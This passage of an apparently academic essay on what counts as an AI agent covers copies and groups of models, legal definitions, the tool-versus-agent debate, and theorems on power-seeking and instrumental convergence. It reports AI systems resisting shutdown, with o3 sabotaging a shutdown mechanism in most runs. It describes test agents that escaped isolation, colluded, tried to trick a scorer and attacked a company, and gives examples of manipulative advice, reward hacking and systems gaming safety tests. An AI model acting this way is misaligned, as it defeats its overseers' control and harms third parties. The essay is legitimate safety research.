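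Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when it was instructed to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The models might also have been repeating patterns from stories about the last survivor of some group, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart by changing the wording of a prompt.

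### Finding the unit from its goals

Identifying agents by their goals is circular. The formal tests detect goals in a system whose inputs and outputs the researcher has already specified, but a researcher who identifies the system by its goals needs to know those goals first. One way to address this is to try several boundaries for the system and compare the results.

Suppose that two copies of a model each search one of two folders in every round, for ten rounds. Before they start, they make a list by tossing a coin, and the list always sends them to different folders. A researcher who watches only one copy sees it choose each folder about half the time. A preference for either folder predicts this no better than guessing, so the copy gets a score of 0 for such a goal on MEG, the measure of goal-directedness. A researcher who treats the pair as one system sees four possible joint choices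 in each round, two of which cover both folders. The pair always makes one of these two, so the goal of covering both folders gives each joint choice a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for guessing:

MEG = 10 × [ln(1/2) − ln(1/4)] = 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9

The pair's behaviour gives clear evidence of a goal, but a single copy's gives none. This doesn't prove that the pair is one agent, since two separate agents could also agree to divide their work. To find out whether it is, the researcher would have to see what happens when the copies' interests conflict, for example when one copy can finish its own task only by abandoning the search.

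Real cases are less clear-cut. Arbel and colleagues mention that systems from different companies can work together, that many running copies exist only briefly, and that developers can copy a model's weights alone or together with the system prompt and the whole conversation. A long-lived product can have its weights, instructions and memories replaced one by one until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour, but two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

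Arbel and colleagues propose to create a unit that the law can recognise, instead of solving these problems one by one. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and it could take legal action only with a digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to give control only to systems that shared those goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like coherent agents. This prediction assumes that AI managers can tell which other systems share their goals. Researchers find that difficult, and AI managers may too.

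### A group case

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the research non-profit METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, so many of their detailed figures are estimates.

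The agents ran on several models, so classifying by weights would divide the group. Counting each running copy separately would give about 700 attackers. There is also a case for treating the group as a single agent, since its members divided up the work and reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt one agent of similar ability could have reached alone. Some members risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, described the group as a "complex mini-society", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

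The apparent self-sacrifice is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program, which would have helped them all. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents tried to recruit others that had little budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose, because the target had already seen the answer in a way that the agents expected would disqualify it. An agent in that position gives up very little by helping. The group also had conflicts, and its coordination sometimes broke down.

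The group was structured more like a firm than a single mind. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed its work on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, including all the central coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack lost momentum. This is weak evidence that the group depended on its coordinators, because many other agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped to trick the scorer. Stopping only the coordinators would be a better test. If other agents took over and continued the same work, that would support treating the group as a unit with its own goal.

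Even the boundary of an individual agent was unclear. A technical reset could return an agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent could still read the messages it had posted. If those messages served as its memory, part of the agent was outside its own run.

The most useful unit depends on what someone wants to do. For stopping the attack, it was the group, because cutting off communication would have affected every member. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack, so contact with the group was a good predictor of taking part. Someone who wanted to prevent a similar incident might look at the weights instead, because OpenAI described the main model involved as highly persistent. Comparing how often agents from different models joined would help show whether the model or the group mattered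 more. For thin identification the answer is simpler, since OpenAI launched all the agents.

### Kinds that depend on a purpose

Several philosophers think that categories in general work like this. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré defended "promiscuous realism", the view that the world contains many real similarities and differences, and that people with different interests can legitimately use different ones to classify the same things. For example, botanists long put garlic and onions in the lily family, but a cook has no use for a category that contains both garlic and ornamental lilies.

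P. D. Magnus, in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* (2012), defines natural kinds relative to a field of study. A category is a natural kind for a field if it helps researchers there predict and explain successfully, and if they would do worse without it. Ingo Brigandt argues that philosophers should focus less on whether a kind is natural and more on which human aims it serves, including social and moral ones. By this standard, "agent" could be a good category for assigning legal responsibility and a poor one for predicting deception, or the reverse.

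One objection to classifying by purpose is that every grouping serves somebody's purpose. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could define "agent" so that none of its products qualified. "Footwear under $100" serves a shopper's purpose, but if that were enough to make it a kind, any list that someone found useful would also be a kind.

Magnus's second requirement already excludes many groupings, because researchers could do just as well without them. Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon offer further tests in *Scientific Kinds* (2015). They assess the whole programme of classification a category belongs to, including its aim and its sorting principles. The principles should fit together, people should be able to test the resulting categories against evidence, and the programme should keep producing successful classifications. Unlike Boyd, Ereshefsky and Reydon don't require a mechanism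 that holds each kind together, partly because microbiologists usefully classify bacteria by overall genetic similarity without identifying such a mechanism. The company's definition of "agent" would do badly on these tests, because no discovery about its products could count against it.

Choosing a category for a purpose also doesn't guarantee that it will serve that purpose. Suppose a regulator wants to deter harmful behaviour and decides to treat all copies of a model as one agent. If the copies don't share goals, penalising one will not influence the rest, as with the twins who are indifferent to each other. Whether the grouping works depends on how the copies behave, which is a good answer to the worry that any classification is as good as any other. But it also means that people need separate evidence for each use, because a category that works for deterrence may not work for forecasting.

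### Legal definitions

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before computer scientists did. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. Both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is a typical example.

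Human control is part of what makes someone a legal agent, whereas AI researchers usually consider a system more of an agent when it needs less human oversight. Legal agency also requires consent, which the technical definitions leave out. The commentary in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a coding system could pass every formal test and still not be a legal agent. An A-corp might be one, because a corporation is a legal person and can act for a principal.

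The European Union's AI Act defines "AI system" rather than "agent". An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, autonomy requires only some independence from human involvement, and a system need not adapt.

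An ordinary thermostat falls outside the Act because it only follows a rule that people wrote. The guidelines also exclude, for example, a chess program that searches through moves and evaluates positions by hand-written rules. AlphaGo's policy network learned from data, so a complete Go program that used it would qualify. Davoody Beni's criterion favours the chess program, which explicitly compares the consequences of its moves. The Commission's line makes more sense if the concern is behaviour that no person specified in advance.

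The Act also distinguishes models from AI systems. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but Arbel and colleagues observe that it doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when one model runs as millions of copies or starts other agents.

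A definition for regulating agents would need to be narrower than the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency, which are how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. The paper treats these as separate from intelligence, so a regulator could in principle limit a system's persistence without making it less capable. The Act's definition doesn't require persistence, so its AI systems include both a spam filter that learned from examples and a coding assistant that works alone for a week.

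## What makes an AI system a tool

Under the working definition, people use a tool's results, and nothing inside the tool pursues an outcome in the world. Someone who calls a system a tool may therefore mean that its designers intended a person to decide what to do with its output, that a person does in fact decide, or that nothing inside the system selects outputs for their effects on the world.

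### Intention, use and internal selection

These criteria can give different answers for the same system.

| System | Designers left the decision to a person | A person decides in practice | Selects outputs for their effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner that scores and displays routes | Yes | Less so if drivers follow it without checking | No |
| Video recommender that takes later viewing into account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
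| Script that restarts a failed server | No | No | No, it follows a fixed rule |

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a real case in which YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that used reinforcement learning. The new system took account of how a recommendation would affect what the viewer did afterwards. Its lead researcher called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and explained that it could lead users towards a different state. Both versions offered videos and let the viewer choose, so both were tools by intention and use, and only the third criterion distinguishes them.

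The script is a device because a simple rule describes it best, but it restarts the server without consulting anyone. A court asking who decided on the restart would care about the second criterion, while a researcher worried about manipulation would care more about the third.

### How philosophers classify artefacts

Philosophers of technology face a similar choice when they ask what determines an artefact's function. Andrea Ferrario's *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists several answers. Some philosophers hold that the designer's intentions fix the function, and others that the users' practices and goals do. A third view is that the function depends on the artefact's role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in an email service. A fourth is that it depends on the artefact's history of selection and use.

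Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas put artefacts with the same function in the same kind. To decide whether two artefacts in a kind are technologically the same, they also compare the *operational principle* (how the parts work together to achieve the purpose) and the *normal configuration* (the arrangement of parts that engineers agree works best). Aeroplanes and rockets both fly, for example, but work on different principles. If this scheme suited AI, "tool" might name the operational principle "calculate and then display", and "agent" the principle "calculate and then act".

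Ferrario finds that the scheme does not transfer directly to AI systems. A broad function such as "to predict" puts medical risk scores in the same kind as military targeting software. A narrower one, such as "to predict credit risk from financial records", avoids this, but designers can always add more detail, creating ever smaller kinds. Each function also lacks a single operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the setting. A hospital may need explanations from a system that predicts heart failure, while few people need them from a spam filter. Unlike electric kettles, most of which are built alike, AI systems usually lack a normal configuration.

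Ferrario replaces the operational principle with a list of commitments that a system must keep, such as accuracy above 90%. Two systems are the same if they have the same function and commitments and keep those commitments to a compatible degree. This could help a regulator decide whether a medical system is still the same system after retraining. It is less useful for identifying tools, since two systems could be equally accurate even if only one chose its answers for their effect on the reader.

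### Separating calculation from action

Karnofsky's proposal does classify systems by how they work. He made it in the second objection of his 2012 critique, which a LessWrong user reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In mathematical notation, his sketch of a tool is:

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), then display a*

A tool uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of each possible action, scores each outcome by what the user asked for, and displays the highest-scoring action. An agent would carry out that action instead. Karnofsky's example was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which could act as an agent by speaking its answer on *Jeopardy!* or as a tool by listing its top candidates with their scores.

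Karnofsky claimed that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, which makes it safer. It could also let people inspect its reasoning and test a goal before anyone gave that goal to an agent. These claims assume that programmers can separate a system's calculations from its actions, which Karnofsky observed they can do in nearly all existing software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of considering actions and scoring them before taking any.

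One objection was that a tool might have to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work with the data it had and output a request for more, with its reasons. Another objection was that an AI would have to improve itself, and so become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

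Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation that Karnofsky had criticised, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He first argued that no program can score every possible action in a hard problem, even when it can work out the result of any single action. Anyone can check what a series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but it took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that solved such problems better than people do would have to carry out original research and write its own code. The "calculate" step would then contain much of what makes an agent hard to build safely.

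Displaying the answer also causes problems. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it claims cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. Requiring plans that people can understand means the program has to model its reader and choose explanations by their expected effect. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

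Yudkowsky argued that calling an AI system a tool does not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, he wrote that he didn't mean to completely deny that tools and agents differ in safety.

### Advice chosen for its effects

An invented example shows when advice becomes manipulation. Surgery cures 80% of patients with some illness, and tablets cure 50%. If a program reports these figures, 60% of patients choose surgery. If it exaggerates the dangers of the tablets, 95% do. Suppose the program chooses its message m by the expected cure rate:

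V(m) = P(surgery | m) × 0.8 + P(tablets | m) × 0.5

V(honest) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

V(exaggerated) = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785

The program would exaggerate, even though its goal is to cure people and it only displays text. A program that only estimates each treatment's cure rate has no such incentive, because its calculation does not include the patient's choice. It would display 80% and 50% regardless of how the patient was likely to react.

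*Reframing Superintelligence* (K. Eric Drexler, 2019) uses this distinction to argue that AI systems can give excellent advice without trying to get people to accept it. They could present several options with the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each. This answers Yudkowsky's second point when the list of options is short. But a plan with ten thousand steps needs a summary, and Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that the summary may leave out a drawback people would care about. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

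### Bounded services and Scientist AI

Drexler more broadly proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Some of these would develop new services, so together they could do everything people might want from a single general-purpose agent. In his main example, a translation system receives a text, produces a translation and is finished. Translating well may require deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but using that knowledge for anything else would waste computing power. Drexler therefore expects training for quality and efficiency to keep the system focused on translation.

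A tool is supposed to be safe because it would have no reason to plan beyond its current task, even if it had superhuman knowledge. This depends on two premises, that developers can divide valuable work into bounded tasks and that optimisation discourages everything outside them. General-purpose language models have weakened the first premise. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system, but a single model can now translate, give advice and write code. Developers can still give such a model one bounded task at a time, so the premise may hold for its use even where it fails for its training.

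The second premise doesn't cover unwanted activity that raises the score. Pressure for efficiency only removes activity that uses more resources than its effect on the score justifies. Gwern mentions that the people who rate language models' answers for training are easily fooled by fluent but wrong text. A translation system that learned to produce smooth sentences for passages it couldn't translate accurately would still be efficient and focused on its task, but it would mislead readers.

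In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues hoped to use such a system to speed up research and as a guardrail that would estimate whether an AI agent's proposed action was likely to cause harm. The system is meant to be safe because its answers would serve no goal beyond describing the world accurately. This assumes that training can produce a highly capable predictor without also producing something that chooses its predictions for their consequences.

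Rewarding a system for accurate predictions does not guarantee that it will act only as a tool. In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that a sufficiently powerful predictor could issue self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a bank would fail 99% of the time if the system predicted its failure, because customers would withdraw their money, but would survive 95% of the time if the system predicted that it was safe. A system that chose the prediction most likely to come true would predict failure and cause it. Developers could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but they would need to know that the system was answering that question.

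### Whether a tool has goals of its own

If "tool" means a system that does not select outputs for their effects, a tool has no goals in the world, almost by definition. Nobody can use the label to find out whether a particular system has goals, because they would have to know that before applying it. If "tool" refers to intention or use, being a tool does not guarantee that a system has no goals. YouTube's newer recommender was a tool in both senses and still selected videos for their effects on viewers.

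Google Maps may be a less clear example of a tool than Karnofsky thought. Gwern observes that Google wants user traffic and advertising revenue, and presumably tests variations on users to increase them. The route-finding program might score routes only by distance and road traffic, while Google keeps whichever display makes people open the app most often. In that case, the outputs are selected for their effects if "Google Maps" includes the process that improves the program, but not if it means the program alone. The program also affects the road traffic it measures, because drivers who all take a recommended shortcut can cause a jam there.

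Goals could also arise inside the calculation. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful search for solutions might need to include planning the search itself. That planning might identify more computers and fewer interruptions as ways to improve the search. Gwern thought this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. This is evidence that training on prediction can produce agent-like behaviour, but a model can write convincing dialogue for a schemer without scheming itself. Similarly, a user could consult the model fine-tuned to argue against shutdown purely for advice, and that use would not show whether its arguments served a goal.

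Researchers could test the inference more directly by asking a system to compare two treatments and changing only what they tell it about the reader. In one version the reader would weigh all the evidence, and in the other they would reject any treatment with a listed side effect. The wording might reasonably differ, but the estimated risks should not. A system that lowered its estimates or left out side effects for the second reader would seem to be choosing what to report to influence the reader's decision. Researchers would need to repeat this with many readers and treatments, since the system might only be copying how people write for nervous patients.

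### Pressure to turn tools into agents

If programmers can replace "carry out the action" with "display the action", as Karnofsky assumes, they can also do the reverse, so it is doubtful that a tool will stay a tool. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a system administrator said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without the user's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix.

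Gwern gives an economic reason for this. Suppose a person's review takes up a fraction h of the time a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human review takes half of a process's time and the machine doing the rest becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster, and review then takes 91% of the time. Even an infinitely fast machine could only double the speed. The better the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. Reviewers may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human players at first improved the results by choosing among suggested moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking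 on the wrong square.

Drexler reaches a different conclusion because he considers different decisions. He agrees that speed will favour direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. But he expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategic decisions, because these take longer and have higher stakes, and a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. Amdahl's law supports this view where human review takes a small share of the total time, since removing the review would then save little. If an AI system proposes a drug, a committee considers it for a week and the clinical trial takes five years, abolishing the committee would save about 0.4% of the total time.

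This doesn't help much if review gradually becomes less careful. A committee can keep its formal authority while approving whatever the system ranks first, and Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system more. The system would still be a tool by its designers' intention, even though it would be making the decisions in practice.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but report, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool at any task, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a system needs to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a material fails, to within one degree. If it can choose each test, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in seven tests. Testing at random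 temperatures would take roughly a hundred.

Gwern's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Gwern draws. It shows that tools benefit from making choices during learning and calculation, but not that they have to act on the world when people use them. The system in the example could display the next temperature to try and let a technician run the test, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection, and it would still need only seven tests. Gwern's "actions" also include choosing which part of an image to process and how much computing to spend on it. These choices can make a system much better without giving it any aim outside the calculation. AlphaGo's policy network became stronger by playing against itself, but a human player could still use the finished network just to suggest moves.

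### One model in two products

Anthropic has offered Claude Opus 4.5 both as a chat assistant and in Claude Code, the scaffold used in *PostTrainBench*. In a chat, a user who asks for a program can read it and decide whether to run it, whereas Claude Code can run it.

The designers had different intentions for the two products. Use can also vary within Claude Code, because a user can have it ask before running commands or let it continue without asking. If a user approves every command without reading it, Claude Code is nominally a tool but works much more like an agent. None of these differences changes the model's weights. If training had given the model a tendency to choose answers for their effects on people, that tendency could appear in the chat product too, even though that product looks more like a tool.

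GPT-5.2 complied with harmful requests more often inside two scientific scaffolds, which suggests that good behaviour in a chat is also weak evidence of good behaviour in a coding product. "Tool" is therefore a poor label for a set of weights. It works better for a specific combination of model, scaffold and permissions, and someone has to check the label again whenever that combination changes.

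### Whether non-agentic systems can compete

Some researchers want developers to stop treating agents as the natural form of advanced AI. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) argues that the concept of an agent brings in human assumptions that may restrict AI design. Gardner and Baulin recommend research on models of the world, distributed systems and computation by physical materials. As part of their evidence, they mapped the research literature and found a persistent gap between theoretical criticism of agents and practical work. This shows that alternatives get less practical attention, but not how well they would perform.

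*Active inference* is a theory that describes agents as acting to minimise surprise, and it represents their beliefs and preferences explicitly. Gardner and Baulin say that in some engineering problems it may need more computation than reinforcement learning that learns a policy more directly. This is a reason to use fewer human concepts in a design, but it isn't evidence that a tool can match an agent, because both methods produce systems that act. Their definition of non-agentic systems, as tools "without the impression of agency", is hard to use for safety because a company could change the impression by rewriting the interface.

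A tool might give answers as good as an agent's and still be too slow to compete. An experiment could test quality and speed separately by giving two groups of users the same model weights and computing budget. In one group the system would only propose steps, and in the other it would carry them out. The experimenters would measure the quality of the final result and the total time, including human review, for tasks ranging from fixing a bug in an hour to planning a month of laboratory work. If the system that only proposed steps produced equally good results but took longer, the experimenters could use Amdahl's law to work out where the delay mattered. If its results were worse even with unlimited time for review, that would support Gwern's stronger claim that tools are less intelligent as well as slower.

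## Whether being an agent predicts dangerous behaviour

According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources, improving themselves and staying in operation. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at Go could both use more computers, and neither can succeed once someone has switched it off. If the thesis is true, people can expect an agent to resist shutdown without knowing its goal. "Agent" would then be a projectible category, in the sense that classifying a system as an agent would help people predict dangerous behaviour.

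### From useful means to dangerous behaviour

Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that highly intelligent agents would seek power to achieve their goals, and Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012. The argument starts with a system that has a final goal and chooses actions that promote it. Some means, such as money and computing power, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in many situations. An intelligent agent will recognise that these means are useful, so many such agents will probably pursue them.

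Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal realisation*: some means would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
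- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, such as one by Joe Carlsmith that Thorstad examines, assume that AI systems will pursue goals in catastrophic ways, which is a stronger claim than that they will pursue goals. Most people pursue money, for example, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

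Defenders of the argument reply that developers will give agents bad goals by accident. Thorstad reviews some of their examples. An agent rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but thinks language models are less prone to them because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It also explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

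Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence about what a model would do as an agent, because a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. In the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues, a language model often picked up keys it didn't need. Picking up a spare key is harmless, however, which fits Thorstad's broader and stronger argument that no known error of this sort comes close to the scale that catastrophic goal pursuit requires.

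### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a mathematical version of the thesis. They represented an agent's world as a finite *Markov decision process*, a set of states with fixed rules for how each action leads from one state to another. Every state has a reward, and a policy is optimal if it collects as much reward as possible, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ. The number γ is between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

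In the main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice. If it goes left, it enters a room where it can settle in one state or alternate between that state and another. If it goes right, it enters a room with two states and can settle in either. It can also shut down, after which it stays in the shutdown state forever.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they average the best result an agent could get from there over many possible reward functions:

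POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The state on the left where the agent can settle falls between these, with a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 7/12 for a patient agent. Its power is below 2/3 because the agent can't stay in one of the left-hand room's two states for two steps in a row.

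An agent rewarded only for being off would switch itself off at once, so not every agent avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues' results are about *most* reward functions, in a special sense. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of the ways of reassigning its rewards among states favour the first action as favour the second. In an example from Thorstad, shutdown is worth 3 per step, the two states the agent can end up in on the left are worth 2 each, and those on the right are worth 1 each. This agent shuts down, but if shutdown and one of the right-hand states swap rewards, it goes right.

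For an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, a simple count gives the result. There are four states where it can stay for ever: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. Shutting down can be the best choice only if no other state in this group has a higher reward. When all the rewards differ, this is true of a quarter of the reassignments:

share favouring shutdown ≤ 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4

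Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the reassignments favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised this bound to three-quarters for the example. By the same reasoning, if an agent can settle in k other states, at most 1/(k + 1) of the reassignments favour shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

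These proofs assume a finite world and an agent that acts optimally and can see the world's full state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the state and that trained policies are rarely optimal, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture but do not prove that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

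Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers many decision-makers that are not optimal, as long as someone could redirect them from one goal to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the analysis to goals learned in training, arguing that an agent that learns any of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this work, points out that "tends to" describes a range of possible goals, not any particular agent. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

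### Whether the count is a forecast

Turner and colleagues count every reassignment of rewards equally, but they point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some assignments much more likely than others. Thorstad goes further, arguing that because an agent acts on the values it has, we can learn little about what it will do from other values it might have had. Turner and colleagues' count could be used to predict behaviour only if training chose reward functions more or less at random.

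A developer's tests could considerably change the odds that a system resists shutdown. Suppose that 75 of 100 candidate systems would resist shutdown and 25 would accept it. If testing removes 95% of those that would resist, about 4 of them remain alongside the 25, and the share that would resist falls from 75% to 13%. But if every system that would resist recognises the tests and behaves well during them, testing removes none and the share stays at 75%. The forecast depends on how well developers can detect bad goals, which the theorems don't address.

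Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how to count states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If the agent could settle in any of 97 states in Dreamland and three outside it, Dreamland would contain the best state in 97% of the reassignments. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, where they would pose no danger.

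Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, but this reply undermines the original count, which treated the states as interchangeable slots for rewards. The problem resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Dividing the same world into states differently can produce different majorities, so a majority supports a prediction only if there is independent reason to think that the division reflects what agents care about.

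Thorstad also argues that the theorems prove the wrong claim. They concern avoiding shutdown, which becomes dangerous when an agent is already doing something harmful. An agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to avoid shutdown. This objection is weaker for people who run AI systems, because they may need to switch off an agent that has a good goal but is making a serious mistake.

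Other philosophers have questioned the steps between having a goal and seeking power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep options open. But disempowering humans could close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Gallow's model also assumes that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes any other, whereas a real agent would probably value similar outcomes similarly.

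*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This seems right after the change, but an agent that foresees the change might see preventing it as a means to its current goal, and Gallow's results suggest a bias in that direction. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports Bostrom's conclusion about danger.

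### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

The theorems start from agents that already maximise something. A separate argument is meant to show that agents will come to maximise something even if they start out less consistent. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay £1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A, pays to swap it for B, then for C, and then for A again, which leaves it £3 poorer with what it had at the start. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

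More elaborate money pumps exploit other inconsistencies in an agent's preferences. From these, people conclude that an agent can be sure of avoiding such losses only if its preferences fit a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected number. Competition, training or the agent's own reflection should then push it towards maximising utility. An agent that maximises one number treats everything else as a means, as the instrumental convergence thesis describes.

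In the LessWrong post *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard objects that this argument assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or values them equally. People often do neither. In an example Beard takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone prefers being a good writer to being a bad one but has no preference between being a good writer and a good lawyer. If they valued the two careers equally, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make them prefer law, but it doesn't.

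A trader might still try to exploit this person by offering them a career as a good lawyer in exchange for their career as a good writer. The person might agree, having no preference against the swap. The trader then offers them a career as a slightly worse writer in exchange for the law career, and they might agree again. They would then have a career they definitely consider worse than their original one. Beard's solution is to give up a current career only for one that is strictly better. The person then refuses the first swap and remains a good writer, without having to rank writing against law.

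A person who follows this rule could still be described as maximising something, but Beard replies that the same is true of almost any behaviour. The money-pump argument was supposed to establish a single ranking of all outcomes, which incomplete preferences do not provide. A drawback of the rule is that where the person ends up depends on where they started.

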